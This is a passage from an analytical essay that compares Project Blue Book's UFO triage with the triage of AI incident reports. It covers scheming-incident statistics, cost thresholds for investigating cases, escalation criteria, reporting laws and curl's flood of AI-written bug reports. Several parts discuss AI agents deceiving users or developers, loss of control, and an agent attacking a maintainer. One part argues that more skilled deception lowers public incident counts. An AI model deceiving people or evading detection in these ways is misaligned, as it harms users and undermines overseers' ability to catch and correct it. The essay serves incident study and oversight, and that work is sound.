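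The 4.9-fold rise is roughly a 1.7-fold rise in reports multiplied by a threefold rise in the share that counted, from 0.21% to 0.61%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran significance tests on the daily rates and found that chance could not plausibly explain the rise. But such tests can't distinguish a change in AI systems from a change in the people who post about them. The team suggests possible causes including more capable models, wider use of agents, AI systems' greater tendency to misbehave and different reporting habits.

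To choose between them, we would need to know how often people used AI agents each month. If use had grown fivefold and incidents had too, an average session would be no more dangerous than before. The study lacked those figures, which the companies have.

The study's successor, the Loss of Control Observatory, counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 in total, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. News outlets covered the July figure under headlines such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

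"Record" is a bit misleading. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a short AI-generated item, gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which would be a narrow record. If the observatory still counts incidents the way the study did, the rate fell by almost half by June and then recovered. Someone who saw only June and July would think that incidents were doubling every month.

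The AI Incident Database shows a much smaller increase. Atherton lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 and 148 for May to July 2026, a rise of just under half. The database covers every kind of AI harm and depends on where its editors look, so it isn't a check on the observatory's figures. But a newspaper could accurately report that AI incidents had risen by almost half if it used the database, or fivefold if it used the observatory.

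### How much of a surge is publicity?

Blue Book also had a surge in reports. Of the 2,199 objects in Battelle's study, 1,501, or 68%, came from 1952. The Washington sightings made UFOs a national story that summer, which gave people more reason to watch the sky. Reports had also been easier to submit since April, when air bases became able to send them directly to the Air Technical Intelligence Center.

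If many of the unidentified cases in quiet years had been genuine, and publicity had then brought in many more ordinary mistakes, the unidentified share of reports should have fallen in 1952. Instead it was about 20%, compared with about 19% for the other years in the study. The simplest reading is that the extra reports in 1952 were much the same mixture as the usual ones and that few of the unidentified cases in any year were genuine. Genuine cases could also have increased at the same rate as the mistakes, but that would be quite a coincidence. Publicity and easier reporting could plausibly account for most of the 1952 surge, although nobody can test this now.

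In the scheming study, by contrast, the share of screened reports that counted as incidents tripled. Publicity that only brought in more of the same reports would have left that share flat. A story that many people repost should lower it, because the reposts add to the reports but count as a single incident. Publicity therefore seems a weaker explanation for the rise up to March 2026 than for the one in 1952. It isn't ruled out, since users may have learned to attach better screenshots, and coding agents produce text logs that make good evidence. The comparison is also rough, because "unidentified" and "scored at least 5" are different labels.

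Publicity can change the content of reports as well as their number. On 9 February 1913 a procession of bright meteors crossed Canada and the north-eastern United States. Nobody had heard of flying saucers then, but airships and aeroplanes were in the news. Several of the nearly 150 witnesses whose accounts survive described an airship, and one described "two tiers of lights strung along the sides". Hartmann found the same illusion among the Zond IV witnesses, some of whom reported a saucer. He concluded that the UFO phenomenon "feeds on itself to a certain extent", because later witnesses report shapes from popular stories.

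News coverage may similarly affect reports about AI. Someone whose coding agent wrongly reports that it saved a file might have called this a bug in 2024. After a month of headlines about deceptive agents, the same person may call it a lie and post a screenshot. The scheming study's scoring model can't fully correct for this, because it scores only what people chose to post.

This makes July 2026 especially hard to interpret. The observatory's count almost doubled in the same month that the news was full of AI systems out of control, with the first break-in story appearing on 16 July. Some simple checks would help. If the daily count was already rising before 16 July, the publicity can't have caused that part of the rise. If many of the posts after that date describe events from May or June, the news probably prompted people to report old experiences. And if the companies' logs show no matching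 increase, most of the surge was in the reporting.

### Measuring how often ordinary cases go unexplained

*m* is the hardest number to argue about sensibly, because each side assumes whatever value suits it. But it can be measured with planted reports. Zond IV provided a similar test by accident.

An organisation would take past failures with well-established causes, such as a routing error or a tool that timed out. It would rewrite them as ordinary users' complaints, with the usual gaps and exaggerations, and mix them into the incoming reports. The sorters wouldn't know which reports were planted. If they failed to explain 22 of 400 planted reports, *m* would be about 5.5%.

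The planted reports have to be as messy as real ones. If the organisation picks only tidy cases with complete logs, the sorters will solve nearly all of them and *m* will be too low. Every real case they fail to explain will then look more suspicious than it should.

AI investigators can also measure *g*, which Blue Book could never have done because it had no alien craft to practise on. Researchers can instruct a model to deceive its user, record what happens, and plant the result as a complaint. Suppose the sorters leave 60 out of 100 of these unexplained, while 10% of all the real reports end up the same way. Rearranging the formula for the residue gives the base rate:

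$$p = \frac{\text{residue} - m}{g - m} = \frac{0.10 - 0.055}{0.60 - 0.055} \approx 8\%$$

About half of the unexplained cases would then be genuine, according to the first formula. The estimate is rough, partly because with only 400 planted reports the true *m* could easily be anywhere from about 3.3% to 7.7%. That uncertainty alone puts the base rate between roughly 4% and 12%. A model that lies on instruction may also be easier or harder to catch than one that lies unprompted.

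Planting reports can't detect very rare cases. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, genuine cases would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the residue. Even with 8,000 planted reports, the uncertainty in *m* would be about half a percentage point, far larger than that addition. Planting reports can show whether a large residue is mostly ordinary, but it could not have shown whether any of Blue Book's 701 unexplained cases was genuine.

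### Cases that nobody reports

All of this applies only to incidents that get reported. According to Eastern Eye, an incident enters the Loss of Control Observatory only if somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Many developers can't share what they see at work because it is confidential. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think only AI companies' internal monitoring could show how much goes unreported.

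The gap appears to be large. According to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, by late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. These episodes aren't confirmed incidents, and many may turn out to be trivial. Even so, the observatory had found fewer than 2,000 incidents in its public posts by August.

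An AI system that is deceiving its user does better if the user never finds out, so the cases that reach a public database are the ones in which the deception failed. Blue Book mostly didn't have this problem, because objects like meteors do nothing to avoid being seen. Pringle's mistake is even easier to make with AI, since a successful deception has no witnesses. He assumed that he would have heard about falling stones, when ridicule was keeping the witnesses quiet.

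A falling number of reports could then be bad news. Suppose AI agents deceive their users 1,000 times in one year, and users notice half of these deceptions and post about 1 in 100 of those they notice. The public count is 5. The next year there are 2,000 deceptions, but the agents have become better at deceiving and users notice only a tenth. If users post at the same rate, the public count drops to 2, and anyone watching it would conclude that the problem was going away.

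A company could avoid this problem by drawing sessions at random from its logs, instead of waiting for complaints, and having people or other models read them closely. If they read 1,000 sessions and find no deception, the rate is probably below 0.3%, by the same calculation as for Blue Book's 12,618 reports. As with Blue Book, this holds only if the readers can recognise a deception that has already fooled the user.

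## How should the stakes change the decision to close a case?

An unexplained case with a 0.16% chance of being genuine, like the one in the earlier example, is almost certainly mundane. Closing it can still be a mistake, because the right decision also depends on the resources an investigation would take and the harm it could prevent.

### The threshold

Let *q* be the chance that the case in hand is genuine, *L* the loss that an investigation could avert if it is, and *C* the cost of investigating. An investigation is worth its cost when

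$$qL > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an investigation costs $5,000 and could avert a loss of $10 million. It is then worth opening if the chance that the case is genuine exceeds 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. At a 0.16% chance, the investigation saves $16,000 on average, about three times its cost. A team that investigated 625 such cases would spend about $3.1 million and expect to find one genuine case, which would save $10 million. The other 624 investigations would find nothing, and a manager reviewing them one by one might well conclude that the team was wasting its time.

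*L* is the loss that investigators could still prevent, which is usually much smaller than the total harm. For example, a genuine case might be on course to do $50 million of damage. If investigators have a 40% chance of recognising it and could then prevent half of the damage, *L* is $10 million. If the damage is complete and can't happen again, *L* is close to zero, however bad the damage was.

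One objection is that a big enough *L* justifies investigating anything. With a trillion dollars at stake, the threshold falls to 1 in 200 million, so anyone could move their report ahead of others by predicting a catastrophe. The sorters should therefore estimate *L* themselves, using facts such as what the AI system had access to, rather than how frightening the report sounds. They should also lower *q* when a claim is extreme and comes with no evidence.

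The rule needs only an average value for *q*, so it works even though nobody knows *q* very precisely. If 0.016% and 1.6% seem equally likely, the average is about 0.8%, far above the threshold. Uncertainty about *q* is therefore often a reason to look, provided the high figure is a serious possibility.

Investigators rarely have to spend the whole $5,000 at once. If a first look at the logs costs $50 and would usually show whether to investigate further, the threshold for that first look is about 1 in 200,000.

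### What an investigation can still prevent

Missing a case could have been at least as serious for Blue Book as it is for people who sort AI incidents. The Robertson Panel feared that false reports would hide a Soviet bomber, and a nuclear attack would have been far worse than anything now in the AI incident databases.

However, Blue Book could do very little about an attack. By the time a witness's letter arrived, a bomber would have reached its target. Radar operators and fighter pilots had to catch it. A slower investigation could still have revealed a new Soviet aircraft before its next flight, which would have been valuable, but *L* was much smaller than the cost of a war. (This is an inference from how Blue Book worked, and the Air Force doesn't seem to have calculated anything of the kind.)

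When an AI incident is reported, much of the harm is often still to come. The same model serves many users at once, so one report may describe something that is also happening to thousands of other people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. It also cites an estimate that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of a wave of sexual deepfakes.

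A fix can also reach all of a model's users. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, at an average cost of $500. If people run two million sessions a day, that is 20 deletions and $10,000 a day. An investigation that gets a fix out 30 days earlier prevents $300,000 in losses.

None of this requires the agent to have deceived anyone. For AI incidents the rule therefore needs a second term, for the loss that investigators can avert when the cause turns out to be ordinary:

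$$qL_{\text{genuine}} + (1-q)L_{\text{mundane}} > C$$

Blue Book's investigations prevented almost no harm, since identifying a light as Venus didn't make anyone safer. For the coding agent, preventing harm can justify an investigation by itself. Even if there is only a 2% chance that a report describes the deletion fault, investigating it saves $6,000 on average and costs $5,000.

### Severity before cause

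Sorters should judge how severe a case is before they know what caused it. Finding the cause can take weeks, and a dangerous fault may go on hurting people in the meantime. The order also matters because a sorter who has decided that an agent merely misread an instruction will tend to rate the damage as minor, and nobody then has a reason to check that explanation.

Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox immediately, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, because they judged that it wasn't necessary for deciding whether to escalate a case and that people sorting reports can rarely determine it.

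A case needs two severity ratings, one for the harm so far and one for the harm that could follow. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale and the potential harm at 4 to 5, so someone who looked only at the first rating might have closed the case.

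The person who reports an incident shouldn't also rate it. LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes a complaint that when people report software flaws, "every report is labeled critical." A label shared by every report can't help anyone decide what to read first.

### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for escalating AI incidents would pick out the right ones. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and arranged them as a flowchart. The first steps are to check whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether it falls within scope. The next is to escalate some events at once, regardless of the harm so far: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of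 control. Later steps cover links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

The team ran ten incidents through the flowchart and asked at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. It then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Escalate**: needs international coordination | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code; the Grok deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network's seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
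| **Alert**: other countries should know or may need support | The exposed Moltbook database; the AI agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer |
| **Discard**: no international response | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small events. A single deepfake might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so the team had to group the images before the case could qualify.

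Grouping similar reports also makes sense under the cost rule, because one investigation can avert losses across the whole group. If an investigation costs $5,000 and the expected saving is $200 per report, a single report doesn't justify it, but a group of 40 does, because the expected saving is then $8,000.

Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfake and psychological harm cases both escalated at the severity step, which requires a rating of at least 4. But they also write that neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, which is a little puzzling. Perhaps they judged the total harm to be severe even though the scale had no way to add it up. That may well be right, but it means the written criteria didn't produce the result by themselves.

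The ricin case shows what happens when the cause is considered before the stakes. It was discarded under the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Those are defensible reasons for deciding that the case needs no international response, which is all "discard" means, but they would be poor reasons for not looking at all. If there were even a 1% chance that a chatbot had helped, asking the likely developers to search their logs would be a small burden compared with the harm that a repeat could do.

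Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Their ten hand-picked cases can show how a rule fails, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate how often it fails.

The most useful proposal concerns harms that never stop. If some fraction of a chatbot's users is always in distress, a rule that escalates whenever there is harm will always be triggered, and people will learn to ignore it. Banks accept that some fraud will occur and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could likewise track how often its users show signs of a crisis and escalate when the rate rises abnormally. But companies don't yet define these harms in the same way, and if each sets its own baseline, a company with a high rate of harm could treat it as normal.

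### What the law requires in December 2026

Some companies have to report serious AI incidents whatever a cost calculation says. The main duties are these:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Formally applies, but most rules for high-risk systems don't yet |
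| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it took effect, but just before then the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product-safety laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*,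 the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, while Article 73 is in the ninth.

So the duty to report seems to apply already, but the rules that determine which systems are "high-risk" seem not to. In practice, then, there may be few or no reports that a provider must make under Article 73 before December 2027. (This is an inference from the dates, and a company that sells such a system should get legal advice.)

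SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) reproduces the article's 2024 wording, which requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the timing must reflect the severity. A provider therefore can't wait for a full explanation before reporting.

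Article 55 covers the models behind products like ChatGPT, if they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. It doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models puts the reporting duty into practice for companies that sign it, and the European Commission has published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report. Reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office, which since the Omnibus also receives serious incident reports about AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

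California's deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, this includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in the way described earlier. New York adopted the same definition but a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the office must also let members of the public report incidents.

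Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU and California for usually requiring harm to occur before an incident must be reported. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know about the theft long before anyone is injured, and may never learn about the injury. The only reporting trigger they found that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm is California's clause on models that deceive their developer.

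These laws determine when a company must report an incident to the authorities, not when it should investigate one. A 0.16% chance that a case is genuine would hardly count as a "reasonable likelihood", but the case can still deserve an investigation under the cost rule.

### curl's flood of reports

A low threshold also has a drawback, because reviewers have limited time. A well-documented recent example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A small team reviews reports of security flaws in curl, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results on his blog.

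Curl began paying rewards for valid reports in 2019, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people began sending in AI-written reports, many of which described flaws that didn't exist. In January 2026 Stenberg wrote that the share of valid reports had fallen from above 15% to below 5%, and that debunking the false ones was exhausting the team. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

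Earlier attempts to filter the reports had failed. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He tried banning people, but they could open new accounts the next day.

The situation then changed quickly, as Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that April.

| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
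|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | | Above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One batch from an AI scanner, November 2026 | 45 reports | 11% |

Almost every report in 2026 still involved AI, but most were now accurate. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing for money. Better AI tools probably mattered more, because Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

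Valid reports proved more work for the curl team than false ones. The team can close a false report once it has debunked it, but for a valid one it also has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. In 2025, fewer than 5 of every 100 reports were valid. At the 2026 rates, the time it took to receive those 100 reports would bring 200, about 31 of them valid, which is at least a sixfold increase in valid reports. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day.

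The team responded by taking no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg thought the break had gone well but acknowledged it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. On 15 September, somebody reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited a month.

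Since 26 October, curl has sorted reports by severity. People now report minor and moderate flaws on a public page where anyone can help, and the team handles only the serious ones in private. Stenberg says the team could quickly judge more than 90% of past reports to be below the "high" grade. Public handling gives attackers more time to exploit the lesser flaws, and the team accepts that risk to cope with the workload. This is a sensible use of stakes in triage, and it works because severity is much quicker to judge than the rest of a report.

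The November batch came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source software for flaws, and listed 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The 11% confirmation rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, because curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest grade of vulnerability. Blue Book's unidentified share had a similar problem, but Stenberg announced the change and anyone can read the individual verdicts.

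Curl hasn't said that the flood of reports caused it to miss a serious flaw, so its experience is evidence of overload but not of missed flaws. AI companies may face the same strain, since Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors produce many alerts that people then have to check.

### When the queue is full

The simple rule applies when a team has time to investigate every case worth investigating. Otherwise, each investigation takes time from other work, so the team should rank its cases by expected saving per hour, *qL*/*t*, where *t* is the number of hours a case takes, and work down the list until the time runs out.

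Suppose a team has 700 hours a week, which cost $100 each, and receives the following cases. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of case | Cases a week | Chance of being genuine | Avertable loss | Hours per case | Expected saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs that suggest concealment | 4 | 5% | $2 million | 50 | $2,000 |
| Small faults with good evidence | 30 | 20% | $50,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
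| Unexplained long shots | 20 | 0.16% | $10 million | 50 | $320 |

Every case here is worth far more than $100 an hour, so under the simple rule the team would investigate them all. That would take 1,500 hours. With 700 hours, the team can finish the suspicious logs and the small faults, but only four of the 20 long shots.

Spending one more hour on a long shot would now save the team $320, so an hour is worth $320 to the team. The threshold for a 50-hour case with $10 million at stake therefore rises from 0.05% to 0.16%. The case from the start of this section had seemed well worth investigating, but now it is only just worth it.

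If the number of small faults doubles to 60, the team will spend all its remaining time on them and won't investigate any long shots. The threshold rises to 0.5%, even though none of the extra reports was bad. The curl project had roughly this problem in 2026.

Worthless reports do more damage. If 500 of them arrive and each takes an hour to reject, the team has 200 hours left, which is only enough for the suspicious logs. It gives up an expected saving of $364,000 that week. A team can cause this itself by lowering its threshold for a first look in the hope of missing fewer incidents.

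The best remedy is to make each report quicker to check. Stenberg asks reporters for a script that reproduces the flaw and a short opening paragraph written by a person. A group that collects AI incidents could ask for the full log and the steps that led to the failure. But it shouldn't reject every report that lacks them, since a frightened user may have only a screenshot.

Investigating a few long shots at random is also worthwhile, even when they rank below other cases. With 60 small faults in the queue, spending 50 hours on a long shot means giving up an expected $50,000 for an expected $16,000. That is a large expected loss, but a team that never looks at these cases can't find out whether 0.16% is the right figure. If the true chance were 1%, the long shots would be worth $2,000 an hour and belong at the top of the list.

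A team that closes a case for lack of time should label it "not investigated" and record its estimates of *q* and *L*. Labeling it "explained" would hide that nobody had investigated it. If ten similar reports arrive the next month, someone can find the old one and use those estimates to work out whether the group is now worth 50 hours.

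## Who should do the sorting?

Outsiders often have the least reason to trust the people with the best evidence about a case. For Project Blue Book, this problem was worst when its staff knew exactly what a witness had seen but weren't allowed to say.

### Planes nobody could mention

In August 1955 the CIA began testing the U-2, a spy plane that flew at 60,000 feet, at least three times as high as most airliners of the time. The early U-2s were silver, and around sunrise and sunset they could reflect sunlight and look like fiery objects to people below. A faster spy plane, the A-12, first flew in 1962.

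*A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history for the CIA's own journal, reports that Blue Book's investigators checked sightings with the U-2 staff in Washington and so learned which ones these planes had caused. They then told the public that those sightings had natural causes, such as ice crystals or a temperature inversion (a layer of warm air above cooler air, which can bend light and radar beams).

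CIA officials who had worked on the two planes estimated that spy flights accounted for "over half of all UFO reports" from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Haines published this estimate without supporting figures, and the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office repeated it in 2024.

The estimate is almost certainly much too high. In *Claim*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, NorCal Dave traced it to just two officials' recollections. One, who had run the A-12's day-to-day affairs, gave Haines his opinion by telephone in 1994, about 30 years after the events. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Friend, who headed Blue Book from about 1958 to early 1963, later called the claim "absolutely not true" and couldn't recall any sighting caused by a U-2.

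The Air Force's yearly totals also count against it. Blue Book logged 487 sightings in 1954, the last full year before the U-2 flew, and 670 in 1956. Even if spy planes caused the whole increase, they would account for only 27% of the 1956 total. The total rose sharply in 1957, but much of that rise seems to have come in November, after the launch of Sputnik 2 gave people a new reason to watch the sky. Plenty of people also report UFOs in the middle of the night, when nobody could have seen a U-2.

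Another contributor to the Metabunk thread suggests that the officials meant half of the *unexplained* reports, which would be only about 2% of the total. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't fit Haines's account, in which the investigators had already explained these sightings to themselves.

The Air Force explained about 78% of Blue Book's cases in 1956. If the officials were right that more than half of all reports were really spy planes, and the files listed them as natural phenomena, roughly two-thirds of those explanations would be false. More likely only a few are, but a reader of the files can't tell which.

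A cover story can also do more damage than silence. Suppose the Air Force tells a witness that she saw the effects of a temperature inversion, and she checks the weather records and finds that there wasn't one. She would be right to think it had misled her, and might then wrongly conclude that it was hiding a spaceship. Haines thinks the deception was perhaps justified, but accepts that it contributed to the later belief in a cover-up.

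Secrecy could make even a correct explanation look suspicious. In 1955 two elderly sisters in Chicago, Mildred and Marie Maier, reported that they had recorded a coded message from a radio programme, supposedly from space. The CIA obtained a copy and found that it was Morse code from an American radio station, but didn't want to admit that the officer who had collected the tape worked for the agency. When Leon Davidson, a chemical engineer interested in UFOs, asked what the message said and who the man was, the Air Force told him that the man was an Air Force officer. A CIA officer then visited Davidson in an Air Force uniform, and later phoned to say that the tape and notes had been destroyed to save filing space. By then Davidson had good reason to doubt anything the government told him about the message, even that it was Morse code.

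One remedy is to give investigators access to the secrets. The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office has an agreement that gives its staff full access to all relevant secret programmes. When they looked into a story that a former officer had touched an alien spacecraft, he told them he had once touched an F-117 stealth fighter. In another case, they decided that a witness had almost certainly watched a real technology test, but they didn't name the test. They are probably right, and they were in a much better position to know than an investigator who could only telephone the U-2 staff. But readers still have to trust them, and fewer people now will. The office cites polls in which about 75% of Americans trusted the government in 1958, and no more than 30% in any year since 2007.

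### Hynek's complaints

In October 1968 Hynek wrote to the Air Force about Blue Book's faults. He said the staff was too small and the project had hardly any exchange with outside scientists. He also said its statistics were poor and it spent too much time on routine cases at the expense of puzzling ones.

Hynek's earlier letters to Major Quintanilla, Blue Book's last head, show some of the reasons for these complaints. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, reproduces them. In January 1966, Hynek and a sergeant set aside three days to review about 900 cases from the previous year. To finish in three eight-hour days, they could spend an average of just over a minute and a half on each case.

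In the same letter, Hynek explained why the labels made the statistics misleading. Many reports under "insufficient data" contained plenty of data, but it was too poor for anyone to identify the object. He warned that critics saw the label as a "handy catch-all" for anything the office couldn't explain. But calling these cases "unidentified" would be even worse, because the public would think something mysterious was going on. He suggested "unidentifiable because of poor data", which would have left "unidentified" for cases with reasonably good evidence, such as more than one observer.

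By the winter of 1967, Hynek was writing to Quintanilla that an object over Ohio was the Moon and one over Colorado was Saturn. Meanwhile, nobody had followed up a report from a member of a military intelligence unit in Saigon, who described oval objects flying at least five times as fast as any jet he had seen. Hynek pointed out that cases like this started rumours that "the Air Force knows all about it", since people couldn't believe the Air Force would ignore such reports.

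Hynek also objected to unsupported explanations. Blue Book had classed photographs from Bear Mountain State Park in New York as a hoax, although its own photo analysis had ruled out double exposure and retouching. He replied that the lack of an explanation wasn't a reason to call something a hoax. Blue Book had attributed a sighting in California to a "charged ice particle plasma", a term Hynek said would be meaningless to a physicist.

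Hynek could only recommend changes, because Quintanilla's office controlled the files and the conclusions about each case. Hynek was hired to find out whether the reports contained anything of scientific value, yet he had to argue for access to them, and in one letter he offered to bring his own paper for the photocopier.

### The outside review

Outside review came after a public embarrassment. In March 1966, Hynek suggested that marsh gas might explain some sightings in Michigan, and newspapers mocked the idea. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, called for an inquiry. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' published record of the April hearing, the committee's chairman told the Secretary of the Air Force that "we can't just write them off" because too many responsible people were concerned.

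The Scientific Advisory Board's committee had recommended that a leading university coordinate a proper study. In October 1966 the University of Colorado accepted a $325,000 contract for 18 months' work, with Condon in charge. He called himself an "agnostic" about UFOs and thought an extraterrestrial origin was improbable but not impossible.

The Condon Committee could investigate reports in ways that Blue Book's tiny office rarely did. It examined 59 cases closely and checked stories of physical evidence, according to the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office. For example, a radio broadcaster claimed that a Navy jet had knocked a piece off a glowing disc near Washington in the summer of 1952. The committee learned that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had a record of such an attack, and that the officer behind the story had retired before it supposedly happened.

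But critics soon accused the committee of deciding the answer in advance. In August 1966 Robert Low, the university administrator who became its coordinator, had written a memo about how to present the study. The "trick", he wrote, would be to make the study look totally objective to the public, while scientists would see a group of nonbelievers with almost no expectation of finding a saucer. In January 1967, with most of the work still to do, Condon said in a public talk that he was inclined to think there was nothing to the subject. A year later Condon fired two members of staff after Low's memo reached McDonald, one of the project's strongest critics.

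Low may have meant "trick" only in the sense of "knack", but the memo and Condon's talk are good evidence that the two men at the top expected a negative result. They are weaker evidence that the staff skewed their findings on individual cases to match. By Hynek's count, the study left about a quarter of its cases unexplained, which would be surprising if the staff had been trying to explain them away. Bias could have done the most harm in Condon's judgement of what those unexplained cases meant, because his conclusion that further study wasn't worthwhile depended on it.

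The committee also had undisclosed help from the CIA. Haines reports that Condon and four colleagues visited the agency's photographic centre in February 1967, and the centre agreed to assist on condition that nobody identified the work as the CIA's. Its analysts debunked a set of photographs from Zanesville, Ohio, and Condon remarked that this was the first scientific analysis of a UFO that would stand up to investigation. The final report left out the agency's part. There is no sign that the analysis was wrong, but people who suspected secret CIA involvement were right.

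The Air Force then wanted a review of the University of Colorado study. A panel of scientists was to provide "an independent assessment", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Review of the University of Colorado Report on Unidentified Flying Objects* (1969). The panel approved of the study but did no investigation of its own. A review like that can find faulty reasoning, but it will usually miss evidence that the original investigators left out.

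Hynek knew Blue Book's files better than almost any other scientist, and in the autumn of 1968 he planned to discuss Condon's findings at a conference. Quintanilla told him that he could "under no circumstances" review them as an Air Force consultant. An organisation can reasonably decide who speaks for it, but this kept an informed critic out of the official review.

### Who holds the evidence about AI

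An AI developer is in much the same position as the Air Force was with the U-2. It usually holds the logs, so it can often find out what happened when nobody else can. It also has commercial and legal reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A customer may forgive a software bug more easily than a deliberate cut in quality, and a court may order less compensation if the user misused the product.

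Wei and Heim describe how, when American regulators asked about possible defects, carmakers denied that there were any and gave misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for the problems it had denied. AI developers may behave differently, but these cases are a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of its own incidents.

Outsiders are more independent, but they mostly have screenshots and news stories to work from. They can also be biased. A company that sells security products benefits when people think AI agents are dangerous, and a group that campaigns about AI risk may get more attention for a case of deception than for a broken tool.

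METR, the evaluation organisation that catalogued 44 agent incidents, is an intermediate case because it runs its own tests and also receives some information from companies. It still warns that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Its more reassuring finding, that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, therefore applies only to incidents that someone detected.

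### Why true reports don't arrive

Whoever sorts the reports has to receive them first. In January 1968 a journalist told Hynek about a wave of sightings around Wellington, Texas, with many independent witnesses. None of them had reported to the Air Force, because they didn't want publicity or ridicule, and the Condon Committee hadn't heard about the case either.

Fear of punishment has a similar effect. Across the industries that Wei and Heim studied, fear of being identified and retaliated against was a primary reason individuals didn't report incidents. This fear persisted even when the system was anonymous. It can also change which kinds of incident people report, so the reports aren't a fair sample.

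An engineer at an AI company could face both problems. If she says that a model seemed to deceive her, her colleagues may think she is gullible. If she tells an outsider, she may break a confidentiality agreement. Her employer has to worry that a written report will end up as evidence in a lawsuit. (This is an inference from other industries, and nobody seems to have measured how many AI reports are lost in this way.)

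Ordinary users may not take their complaints to a public body. In a European poll about faulty products, 81% of consumers who had a problem told the shop or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer, but only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, companies will receive most of the complaints, and any public body will depend on what the companies pass on.

### Three places to send a report

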